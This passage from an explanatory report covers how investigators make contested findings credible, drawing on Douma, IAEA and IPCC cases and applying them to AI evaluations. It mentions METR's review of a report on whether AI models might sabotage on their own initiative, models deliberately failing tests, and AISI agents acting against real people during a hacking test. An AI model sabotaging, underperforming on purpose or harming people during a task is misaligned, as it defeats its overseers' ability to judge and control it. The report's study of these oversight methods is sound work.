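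Another option is to show everything to a reviewer who promises secrecy and then tells the public whether the hidden parts matter. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this for several developers. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the full and redacted versions of a report on whether its models might act harmfully on their own initiative. METR assessed how much Anthropic had cut, why, how the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether anything hidden was relevant to METR's disagreements with the report.

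METR found that Anthropic's cuts to the public version were small and mostly concerned training methods. Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers could tell that the surrounding text was complete. METR also asked for a summary of some hidden information about how much the models' abilities differed, because its own conclusions partly depended on that information. In response, Anthropic described in the public version what kind of evidence it had shared. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of important assumptions, so readers have to take METR's word about them.

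METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report in the same way. It then extended the idea to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). At the top of that report, METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers could not work that out from the redactions themselves.

Confidential review depends on trust in the reviewer. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organization takes no payment for this work, although companies give it free access to their models. An official in Beijing might still see this as one American organization vouching for another. If State A's test needed a confidential reviewer, it would help to let uncommitted governments choose one.

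*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that a developer set its criteria for redaction in advance, to limit its discretion over what to cut. Otherwise, the developer could label a fact sensitive after finding out that it is awkward.

### A fingerprint first and the test later

Suppose State A's evaluators want to keep their simulated network secret. If they publish it before the test, the developer can train the model to get through it, or to fail. If they never publish it, nobody can check State A's claim that they planted an easy way in. In the custody record for this test, State A received a sealed drive with the network on it, which is fine if the team never means to use that network again. A team that wants to reuse it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint instead:

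1. Before the first run, the team puts the network, the model's instructions, the scoring program and the definition of success into one file. It adds a long random number to prevent guessing.
2. It computes the file's fingerprint, publishes it and names the date on which it will release the file.
3. It runs the test and announces 14 successes in 20 runs, still without releasing the network.
4. On the promised date it releases the file. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and confirm that the team changed nothing after seeing the result or hearing State A's complaint.

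State A's experts can then look for the easy way in. If the model is open-weight, they can also repeat the test.

However, State A may complain for a year before the release date arrives. To deal with this, the team could build ten smaller networks, run the model twice on each and publish all ten fingerprints at the start. When State A objects, the team would open three networks chosen by public lottery and keep the other seven secret for future tests.

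The lottery is a strong check against wholesale fraud. If the model can't get into any of the networks and the team produced all 14 successes by planting hints, then with two runs on each network, it must have planted hints in at least seven. The chance that the lottery would pick only networks without planted hints is then at most 1 in 120. The lottery is much less likely to catch a single faulty network, which it would pick only 30% of the time, but that network could account for no more than two of the 14 successes.

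The team has to publish its fingerprints as one complete list, because otherwise it could deposit fifty versions of the test and open only the ones that make it look good. Someone outside the team has to run the lottery. The custody record has to show that the team ran the model on the network in the file, because the fingerprint can't. If a network contains an unpatched flaw in real software, the team shouldn't release it, so cleared reviewers would have to open the file in private.

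### How AI developers describe their tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A developer following the standard states which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, how it tried to draw out the model's abilities and how well human experts did on a comparable test. The developer also states what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it decided this in advance, as well as how long its staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed.

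Under the STREAM standard, developers who withhold a detail because it is too dangerous to publish should share it with an independent body, such as a government institute, and print a statement from that body. STREAM only covers reporting, so a developer could score full marks for an honest description of a bad test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which were written before it existed. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed then available. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. None included a sample question, a full description of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a concrete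 statement of what would have proved its conclusions wrong. Results also varied by test. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another, and Google's best result was 5 of 19.

One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. It scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1, which suggested that the new model was no more capable. When the test's designers, SecureBio, later gave both models a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but not how it might affect the result, so a reader could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from an accurate score.

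Reports of AI tests in general still left out important details in 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, test and scoring method, the reports omitted at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the testers allowed in the model's answers or how long those answers could be. For 180 pairings of a model with a test, where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none. These figures come mostly from public benchmarks and leaderboards, so they are weak evidence about developers' long safety reports, and some of the missing settings may be in documents that the database does not cover.

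Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairings of model and test had results from only one party. Where they could compare scores from several organizations, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in just over half of the comparisons. A government that dislikes a score can therefore often find another to quote, and without the test settings nobody can explain the difference.

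According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most of the AI evaluation reports it examined omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and what access they had to the model. The OPCW withholds much the same information about its outside experts, but AI evaluators rarely face the same physical danger.

### The British institute's setup error

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. It had spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps and had not planted any route in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra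 succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. A sceptic would ask about any runs that did not finish.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes the many limitations the institute disclosed. Nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it, one of Windows' standard protections was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards. It had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected systems directly from their starting point, when they should first have had to break into the machines on the network's outer edge.

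The mistake weakens the conclusion that the models could have completed the whole attack from outside. It has less effect on the conclusion that they could take over well-protected systems once they could reach them. It probably doesn't explain why the new models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, since the fault was in the network and the older model presumably had the same advantage.

The admission can make the institute more or less believable, depending on what a reader infers from it. It shows that the institute makes mistakes, which is a reason to raise the false-alarm rate in the capture formula, but it also suggests that nobody is controlling the results, which makes capture less likely. Suppose an honest body would disclose such an error 80% of the time and a captured one only 20%. A reader who began with a 10% suspicion of capture should lower it to about 3%. If the false-alarm rate stays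 at 1%, the multiplier rises from 8.3 to about 25. If the reader also raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, the multiplier still rises, to about 12. The admission does harm only if the reader now puts that rate above about 8%.

Those percentages are invented. A captured body that understood the reasoning could also confess to trivial mistakes to look honest. An admission is better evidence of honesty when it undercuts the body's main result, as this one did. A body gets little credit for candour if it admits an error only after an opponent has found it.

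No one has yet mounted an organized challenge to the result over the router fault. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, so it had little reason to dispute the result. Even without an opponent, the result got more attention than the caveats. Constantin's headline cited a single run of just over five hours, although the median was 15.4 hours, and the article mentioned the router fault only further down. A hostile government would quote only the fault. Investigators can limit both problems by stating the fault and its likely effect in the same sentence as the result.

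In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed that February from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had discovered that it failed to consider the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, and it said this made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. Admissions like this should make readers trust a company's candour more but its risk assessments somewhat less.

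An admission is also more useful if the body fixes the problem. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its hacking tests, and it paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the new internet access controls and live monitoring that AISI added before resuming. Outsiders can compare what AISI promised in August with what it reported in October.

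### Demands for openness as a means of attack

A government can ask for data that it knows investigators have promised to protect, then present their refusal as proof of guilt. Such a demand is easy to make and sounds reasonable to people who don't know why the data are secret. Two American measures show how hard it can be to tell this tactic from a sincere attempt to improve science.

In January 2021, in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a transparency rule for the studies behind its regulations. Under the rule, the agency would give more weight to studies of how harm increases with exposure to a pollutant if outsiders could check their underlying data. The agency's head, Andrew Wheeler, argued that the public should be able to see the science behind regulations. That principle is fair, since people who pay for a regulation have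 good reason to want to check the evidence for it.

Critics replied that the data were often people's medical histories. The Harvard Six Cities study of 1993 followed about 8,000 adults and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. Its researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and opponents of air-pollution regulation had long called the work "secret science". The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis, known for exposing unreliable studies, favoured sharing data but warned in 2018 that an earlier, stricter version of the rule would all but eliminate science from the agency's decisions, because so few existing studies met the requirement. The rule also had an unflattering precedent from 1996, when a lawyer advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds to seek new procedural requirements for the EPA's science instead of arguing about the evidence on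 second-hand smoke.

The Six Cities study had already passed an independent check. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, arranged for a separate team to examine the confidential records, and in 2000 the team reported that it had reproduced the main results. The demand for verification had therefore been reasonable, and cleared reviewers had met it without exposing anyone's medical history. The final rule allowed this kind of restricted access, but it also let the EPA's head grant exemptions case by case, so a political appointee could have decided which studies to excuse. A federal court threw the rule out on 1 February 2021, before anyone could see how it would work in practice. The court acted at the request of the new administration, after finding that the EPA had wrongly put the rule into effect immediately.

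The executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which Trump signed in May 2025, calls for science across the federal government to be reproducible, transparent about errors and uncertainty, and open to being proved wrong. Agencies must publish the data and models behind their most influential findings where the law allows. Its defenders, including the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, point to the many published results that other researchers have failed to reproduce. The order also cites a federal fisheries agency's use of worst-case assumptions about the danger to right whales, an approach that an appeals court rejected in 2023.

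Most critics accept these principles but object to how the order enforces them. Each agency's head chooses a senior appointee who handles alleged violations, can have scientific information corrected and can refer staff for discipline. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that officials could use these powers to suppress findings they disliked. Their concern is reasonable, because every study has some uncertainty or missing detail that a hostile official could call a violation. The order has not guaranteed openness either. It applies to the Commerce Department, whose AI centre has since stopped publishing its safety reports.

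One way to test whether a demand for openness is sincere is to offer a check that protects the secret, since someone who wants to verify the finding has more reason to accept than someone who wants a grievance. When Russia demanded the Salisbury laboratory data, the OPCW could have offered to let chemists from several uncommitted countries read the laboratories' reports in The Hague, with the laboratories' names removed. Russia's response would have helped those countries judge whether it really wanted the data.

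State A might demand all ten networks, every log and the names of the evaluators. The team could open three networks chosen by lottery, along with their logs, and let experts from two states that haven't taken a side examine the rest in private. If the evaluators fear retaliation, the team could withhold their names and publish their qualifications, types of employer and sources of funding. It should announce these terms before the first run, because terms set after State A complains will look like concessions.

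## Standards of proof and the testing of rival explanations

Even when investigators publish everything they safely can, readers may disagree about how much evidence is enough to accuse a government of gassing its own citizens. Some will accept a strong likelihood, while others want near-certainty. Investigators therefore adopt a standard of proof, the strength of evidence they require before stating a conclusion.

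### From suspicion to proof

The usual standards come from law. Only the balance of probabilities has an agreed number, which is anything above 50%.

| Standard | What it requires | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that suggest a violation | Opening an investigation |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough reliable information to persuade a careful person, though other explanations may remain possible | UN commissions of inquiry, the OPCW's attribution team, arrest warrants at the International Criminal Court |
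| Balance of probabilities | The conclusion is more likely than not | Civil cases in English-speaking countries |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The conclusion is much more likely than not | Some serious civil cases in the United States |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative explanation remains | Criminal convictions |

The right standard of proof depends on which mistake would do more harm. If a false accusation does harm F and a missed violation does harm M, a body that wants to minimize expected harm should report a violation once its probability exceeds F / (F + M). The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With F at ten and M at one, the threshold is 91%. A mistaken arrest warrant does less damage than a mistaken conviction, so judges can reasonably issue warrants on weaker evidence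 than a conviction requires.

The choice of standard of proof can decide a case. In March 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court left genocide out of an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable explanation of the evidence. The appeals judges ruled that this test was too strict for a warrant, and in July 2010 the court added genocide under the lower standard.

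Opponents can also exploit the wording of a finding. They can treat a single unexplained detail as refuting a claim of certainty, or say that a finding of "reasonable grounds" proves nothing. Investigators in Syria made this worse by expressing their confidence in different terms, and most readers could not tell which was the strongest. Sellström's team found "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin rockets at Ghouta, the Joint Investigative Mechanism was "confident" that the Syrian government had released the sarin at Khan Shaykhun, and the attribution team has used the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe".

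### Why the OPCW separates what happened from who did it

When the OPCW set up its Fact-Finding Mission in 2014, Syria could admit the inspectors knowing they had no mandate to assign blame. The mission reached Douma in April 2018, whereas Syria never admitted the attribution team while Assad was in power. Separating fact-finding from attribution also left room for partial agreement. In 2019 Russia told the UN that it did not dispute that the Douma cylinders may have contained chlorine, though it still said the attack had been staged.

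After Russia's veto closed the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2017, no international technical team was responsible for naming culprits until June 2018, when the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to create the attribution team. Russia maintains that the member states had no power to create it. When the team asked Russia in 2022 for evidence about Douma, Russia replied that the vote was invalid and that it therefore had no duty to cooperate. This objection is to the team's authority and doesn't depend on what the evidence shows.

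Separating fact-finding from attribution caused a delay. The Fact-Finding Mission reported on Douma in March 2019, but the attribution team didn't begin its investigation until January 2021. That July, Syria announced that an airstrike had destroyed the two cylinders, so the team had to work from the mission's samples, measurements and photographs.

It also meant that the team started from the mission's findings and could have repeated the mission's mistakes. To reduce this risk, the team went back to the laboratory data, sent material to a third designated laboratory and a forensic institute, and hired a chemist who had not worked on the case.

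### The Douma report

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon, but said only that the chemical was "likely" chlorine gas. It said it was "possible" that the gas came from two yellow cylinders, one on the roof of an apartment building and the other on a bed in a building nearby.

The attribution team went further in its January 2023 report (OPCW 2023), finding reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian Arab Air Force helicopter, under the control of the Tiger Forces, dropped both cylinders on the evening of 7 April 2018. Chlorine from the rooftop cylinder killed 43 people whom the team could name. The investigators had reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples, and consulted ten outside specialists.

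Russia and Syria said rebels and rescue workers had staged the scene with Western help. The team broke this claim into versions it could test, such as bleach sprayed to imitate chlorine, bodies brought from elsewhere, and cylinders carried in by hand or dropped from a neighbouring building.

Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so the chemists looked for what it leaves behind. The gas reacts with chemicals called phenols, adding chlorine atoms one at a time. Bleach can add three, but adding a fourth is much harder, and the scientific literature contains no record of bleach doing it. Laboratories found the four-chlorine product in the room under the rooftop cylinder, and on a pillow cover and paint near the cylinder on the bed. Some pesticides also contain it, but always with much more of a five-chlorine relative that was absent from these samples. Concrete from the street outside the first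 building contained only lightly chlorinated phenols, as expected if gas had spread down from the roof.

This evidence rules out bleach much better than it rules out rebels opening a real cylinder of chlorine, so the evidence about how the cylinders arrived is crucial. The cylinder on the bed had come through a reinforced concrete roof, which the team's experts said required a speed of at least 50 metres per second. The only taller building close enough would have allowed a fall of less than 16 metres. Anyone can check with school physics that, even without air resistance, a 16-metre fall produces only about 18 metres per second, and that reaching 50 takes a fall of about 127 metres. The team's simulations, which included air resistance, put the minimum height at about 140 metres.

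The remaining explanation is that people carried the cylinders in, which an internal OPCW engineering assessment had favoured. Each cylinder with its metal frame weighed about 300 kilograms when full. People would have had to carry both up several flights of stairs during heavy shelling, and find or make holes to match. The team considered this "highly unlikely". It cited the damage to the cylinders, and steel bars in the concrete that hand tools could not have bent that way.

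The team also checked whether someone had brought the bodies in from elsewhere. Verified images showed no blast or bullet wounds, and the stiffness of the bodies indicated that the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. The team admitted that none of the symptoms was unique to chlorine, so the symptoms support the finding only together with the chemical evidence.

Other parts of the evidence are less persuasive than they look. The team's missile expert simulated almost 80,000 falls to explain why one cylinder landed nose-down and the other nearly flat. In one example, changing the angle of release from 101 to 105 degrees turned a flat landing into a nose-down one. Simulations this sensitive can show that a helicopter could have produced both scenes, but they are weak evidence that one did.

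The attribution to Syria's air force is weaker still. Flight observers recorded five helicopters of the right type over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38, and witnesses placed the attack at about that time. The helicopters had come from Dumayr airbase, where the Tiger Forces had a squadron, but Russia flew the same type in Syria and also had forces at Dumayr. The team relied partly on earlier chlorine attacks by Syrian helicopters, and partly on having no conclusive information that anyone else had flown these. Neither government supplied flight records. The report's times are also slightly inconsistent. In one passage, no helicopter leaves Dumayr between 17:40 and 19:04, but in another, two leave at 19:00. The four-minute discrepancy hardly matters, but a hostile reader could use it against the report.

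The team could not establish whether one helicopter or two had dropped the cylinders, or who gave the order. At least two sources said that the Tiger Forces' commander, Souheil al-Hassan, had asked for chlorine munitions that evening. The team could not corroborate this and did not rely on it, which is some evidence that it applied its standard honestly.

The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" covers every claim, from the use of chlorine to the ownership of the helicopter. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that chlorine was used, 95% sure that it came from the air if so, and 90% sure that the helicopter was Syrian if both are true. The whole conclusion is then about 85% likely. Reporting the confidence in each claim separately would have shown readers which claims they could reasonably doubt.

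Syria dismissed the finding within a week, according to ICTJ's *Syria Slams Chemical Watchdog Report on 2018 Attack* (2023). At the UN Security Council's *9255th meeting* (2023), Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, objected to the presence of the team's coordinator and said Russia would ask him no questions. Nebenzia also complained that the investigators often relied on open sources without data from the site, according to TASS's *OPCW’s findings on Syria’s Douma incident beyond any criticism*. His complaint is wrong about the chemistry, because the Fact-Finding Mission had collected 64 samples from the two buildings. It is fairer about the flights, but Russia was one of the two governments that could have supplied better evidence.

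### Evidence since the fall of Assad

Much more evidence has become available since December 2024. By March 2026, OPCW staff had visited 20 sites that may have belonged to the former government's chemical weapons programme and found signs of chemical warfare agents at two of them. In January, Syria's new authorities handed over 34 boxes of documents totalling more than 50,000 pages, as the OPCW reported to its Executive Council. This evidence supports the OPCW's earlier conclusion that Assad's government concealed part of its programme. It makes that government's denials less believable in general, but doesn't show who flew over Douma.

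In new testimony about Douma, two doctors and a nurse who had treated the wounded there said that Assad's government had coerced them into giving international investigators false testimony (Abou Rahal, *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*, 2024). Tawfik Diab, who lost his wife and four children, had to deny for six years how they died (Michigan Public, *Syrians can finally tell their stories about Assad's chemical attacks*, 2024). He said that security forces took him away ten days after the attack (The World, *Survivors of Assad regime’s chemical attacks are demanding justice — and support*, 2025).

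People may also have reasons to say what a new government wants to hear. But these accounts agree with the 2023 report, which found reliable indications that medical staff and rescuers had been threatened. The accounts weaken one argument that the attack was staged, which relied on Douma residents, including hospital workers, whom Russia brought to The Hague in April 2018 to deny that there had been a chemical attack. They add little evidence about who carried out the attack, because a doctor in a basement could not see who was flying the helicopter.

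Flight records could test the 2023 finding in a way that its investigators could not have arranged. The OPCW has asked Syria for logs and flight records from military sites as part of its current investigations. If Dumayr's records for 7 April 2018 have survived, they might show whether the helicopters were Syrian and whether one or two carried the cylinders.

A cooperative government can still lose evidence. OPCW inspectors went to a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which they had asked the authorities to safeguard. Officials told them the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed by a scrapyard. The government says it is investigating.

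### "No indication of" and "unable to verify"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws its conclusions about each country roughly once a year by comparing the state's declarations, inspectors' measurements, and other information such as satellite images and news reports, as Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. If nothing conflicts, the agency reports "no indication" that the state has diverted declared nuclear material. It adds that it found no indication of undeclared material only where it has wider access and has finished a broader evaluation.

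Readers misuse the phrase by treating it as proof that nothing is wrong. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency's inspectors correctly found nothing wrong with the material Iraq had declared, but their finding did not cover the secret weapons programme Iraq was running elsewhere.

A finding of "no indication" is more reassuring when inspectors were more likely to notice a violation. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is hiding something. If inspectors would catch nine violations in ten, a finding of "no indication" lowers that chance to about 1%, but if they would catch only two in ten, the chance falls only to about 8%.

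"Unable to verify" means that the inspectors lack the information to reach a conclusion. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that it could not provide assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful, but also that it had no credible indications of a current, undeclared and organized weapons programme. These statements could both be true, but each side quoted the one that supported its position. Governments that wanted more pressure on Iran presented the lack of assurance as though it were evidence of a bomb. After Israel attacked in June, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and Iran's foreign ministry accused him of having obscured this.

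A failure to verify can itself be evidence, because a state with something to hide has more reason to refuse access. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make non-cooperation a violation in its own right. Inspectors could then report a refusal as a fact, without guessing the reason for it. They would also need to record why they had no access, since a state that refuses entry is in a different position from one whose sites have just been bombed.

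### What a test result allows AI evaluators to conclude

AI developers also use a version of this phrase. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons. It had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The formula for choosing a standard can justify this decision. If missing a dangerous ability would be 19 times as harmful as adding unneeded safeguards, a developer should add them once there is a 5% chance that the model has the ability. "Cannot rule out" can therefore be a reason for precaution, but a headline that reports it as a finding of danger is wrong.

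However, the phrase is almost always true, so readers learn little from it without a number. If a model fails a test 20 times out of 20, the evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate on that test is below about 14%. To bring that limit down to 1%, they would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the limit would apply only to that test, with the tools and instructions they used.

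A threshold is incomplete until the evaluators say how sure they must be that a model has crossed it. Suppose State A's evaluators set theirs at a 50% success rate, and the model scores 14 out of 20. If they go by the score alone, the model is well over the threshold. If they require the whole 95% interval to lie above 50%, it falls just short, because the interval starts at 48%. A score of 15 would have been enough. Going by the score alone raises more false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 40% would score at least 10 out of 20, and so reach the threshold, about a quarter of the time.

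Applying a result from a simulated network to a real one requires more evidence. Suppose an intrusion has 32 steps, as in the British institute's simulated network The Last Ones, and a real company's defenders have a 5% chance of stopping the model at each step. The model would avoid being stopped only about 19% of the time, so a 70% success rate in the simulation would fall to about 14%. But an attacker can try more than one company. With independent attempts on ten similar companies, the chance of at least one success would be about 77%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test without defenders can greatly overstate the danger to one company while the danger to companies in general remains high.

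### State A's finding in three strengths

The evaluators could report their result in any of these ways:

1. Record: the model with this fingerprint completed our simulated intrusion in 14 of 20 runs.
2. Ability: there are reasonable grounds to believe that the model can break into a small company's network without human help if nobody is defending it.
3. Danger: the release of this model makes successful attacks on real companies substantially more likely.

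| State A's objection | Does the record survive? | Does the ability claim survive? | Does the danger claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team left out failed runs | Not if true | Not if true | Not if true |
| The network contained an accidental hint | Yes | Only if the model also got into other networks | Only if the model also got into other networks |
| Our own experts got 9 out of 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the estimated danger falls |
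| Real companies have defenders | Yes | Yes, because it excludes them | Only if the team tested the model against defenders |
| Attackers already have tools this good | Yes | Yes | Only if the team compared attackers with and without the model |

The record withstands most objections but is the least useful to a ministry deciding whether to restrict the model. The ministry wants to know whether the danger claim is true, but 20 runs on one network can't support that claim. If the team had tried other networks, it could publish the record and the ability claim as findings and list the experiments still needed to support the danger claim. State A could not then discredit the record by attacking a prediction about real companies.

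### Acting on ambiguous findings

Governments sometimes have to respond before anyone can prove the strongest claim. In their 2025 proposal for verifying AI agreements, Baker and colleagues set out increasingly severe responses to inconclusive evidence. Inspectors would start by asking for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from all sides. They could then investigate the suspicious site or organization more intensively, much as the IAEA remeasures a facility's whole stock when its figures are unclear. If that failed, they could ask for more intrusive access, such as reading a developer's code. In an emergency, they could demand that some or all of the state's AI computing clusters be switched off while they investigated. Finally, governments could impose part of a penalty.

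For State A, the record alone would justify asking for clarification and repeating the test jointly. The ability claim might justify inspecting the developer more closely and imposing temporary safeguards. A long shutdown would need much better evidence of danger, because it would be very expensive if the evaluators were wrong.

Partial penalties are meant to deter a state from committing a major violation through many small, ambiguous ones. If five independent incidents each have a 30% chance of being a violation, there is an 83% chance that at least one is. But if all five reports depend on the same faulty test, they may be no stronger evidence than a single report. Partial penalties would also punish some innocent states, and a captured inspectorate could produce ambiguous findings with little effort. It would be safer to reserve partial penalties for cases in which a second, independent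 body shares the suspicion.

### When opponents quote the caution

Opponents can quote careful wording against the finding it describes. For almost four years, anyone who believed rebels had staged the Douma attack could point out that the OPCW's own mission called the cylinders only a "possible" source of the chlorine. Some officials therefore conclude that they should sound more certain than they are.

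Overstating a finding can do more damage than stating it cautiously. At the Security Council in February 2023, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said the Douma report provided "proof that it would have been impossible" to stage the attack by placing the cylinders by hand. The report's wording was "highly unlikely". Arias also said the Fact-Finding Mission had determined that somebody used highly concentrated chlorine gas, though the mission had called this only likely. Sympathetic journalists also strengthened the wording, as Rozei (2023) did in *OPCW Confirms More Syrian Chemical Weapons Use*. A critic who compares the speech with the report can show a real discrepancy, and can then more easily cast doubt on the rest of the findings.

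Officials may also overestimate how much trust they would lose by stating uncertainty precisely. In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range with a number reduced trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. Their subjects read about topics such as unemployment, and no government was campaigning against the figures, so the effect could be larger in a dispute between states.

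It helps to explain the standard of proof next to the conclusion and to state any limit in the same sentence as the result, as with the British institute's router fault. State A's evaluators could write that the model broke into an undefended simulated network in 14 of 20 runs, and that they do not know how it would do against defenders. State A would probably quote only the second half, but a ministry that looked up the sentence would also find the 14 successes.

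## Peer review and the accused state's right to reply

Investigators can defend a conclusion more easily if someone tried to find fault with it before publication. Officials often answer criticism by saying that a report was peer reviewed, but they use the term for at least four practices. A sceptical foreign ministry should trust some of these much more than others. In all of them, reviewers read what the investigators wrote and judge whether the evidence supports it, but nobody repeats the measurement.

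### Four practices called peer review

| Practice | Who selects the reviewers | What they see | Does the public see the comments? | What a hostile state can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal checking | The body's own managers | Everything, including secret material | Almost never | Say that colleagues approve one another's work |
| Consulting chosen experts | The investigators | Whatever the investigators give them | Rarely | Say that the team picked people who would agree |
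| Outside review | An editor, a separate committee, or the reviewers themselves by signing up | A full draft, sometimes with the data | Sometimes | Send its own experts, swamp the authors with comments or leak the draft |
| Government approval | Each government sends its own delegates | The summary and the full report | Sometimes the written comments, but not the bargaining | Delete awkward passages or delay the report |

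Internal checking catches slips, and it may be the only review possible for material that outsiders can't see. But it doesn't reduce suspicion that the reviewing body has been captured, because a captured body's staff would approve its reports too.

Consulting experts helps more, though it matters how the team selected them. The OPCW (2019) said that the three unnamed experts it consulted about Douma came from three countries and used different methods. If experts in general were evenly split on a question, three picked at random would all side with the investigators only about 12% of the time. But a team that quietly asked ten and mentioned only those who agreed would have at least three to mention about 95% of the time. There is no evidence that the OPCW did this, but readers can't rule it out without knowing how many experts it approached. Investigators could let readers rule it out by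 depositing the list of experts with an outsider before contacting any of them.

A state can object to almost any choice of reviewers. Russia complained that the Douma experts were anonymous. Russia (2020) also argued that the mission should rely primarily on the OPCW's own staff, while its envoy, according to TASS, wanted the OPCW to keep member states informed so that their experts could take part.

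### How the climate panel reviews its reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has more experience of review under political pressure than almost any other body. Its member governments commission reports from volunteer scientists, who assess published research rather than taking new measurements. Oil exporters, low-lying islands and large emitters all have a stake in the wording.

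Under the IPCC's rules (2013), reports go through two main rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and then governments and experts comment on the second. Two to four review editors for each chapter check that the authors take the comments seriously, but the authors have the final say. After accepting the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, every comment and the authors' responses.

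This creates a lot of work. Drafts of the 2007 assessment drew about 90,000 comments, according to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010). Even at five minutes each, reading and answering them would take 7,500 hours. Some people the council consulted feared that campaigners could deliberately overwhelm the authors, and suggested requiring reviewers to supply evidence for their comments.

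The published record was useful when the panel made an embarrassing mistake. The 2007 assessment, citing a report by the campaign group WWF, said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this, saying that the glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. After the error became a scandal in early 2010, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures.

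The InterAcademy Council traced the mistake through the review comments. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticized it. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out the contradiction. Another, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, wrote that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya seemed to be growing and supplied references. The authors left the contradiction in place and noted that they could not get Fowler's references. The review editors did not insist on a better answer.

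The Indian government reviewed the claim better than most of the experts did. Commenting on the draft summary, it called the claim "very drastic" and asked the authors to support it with a reference or delete it. The authors removed the boxes of regional examples from the summary and shortened what remained, but the error stayed in the chapter. A government with a stake in a finding can therefore be a useful reviewer if the authors judge its comments on the evidence.

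### What the 2010 review changed

The InterAcademy Council judged the process successful overall but wanted stronger review editors. It recommended that these editors summarize the most important criticisms so authors could answer those in detail and spend less time on trivial ones. It also asked that governments submit written comments before the meeting that approves the summary.

In November 2011 the IPCC accepted new guidance for review editors and raised the maximum number of editors per chapter from two to four (IPCC, 2011). It also wrote into its rules its existing practice of having governments comment in writing before the approval meeting, and endorsed letting experts sign up as reviewers through its websites. Open sign-up weakens the complaint that a body excludes its critics, though it also makes it easier to flood the review. The revised rules included a procedure for investigating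 alleged errors, which would have helped in 2010, when critics complained that the panel was slow to respond.

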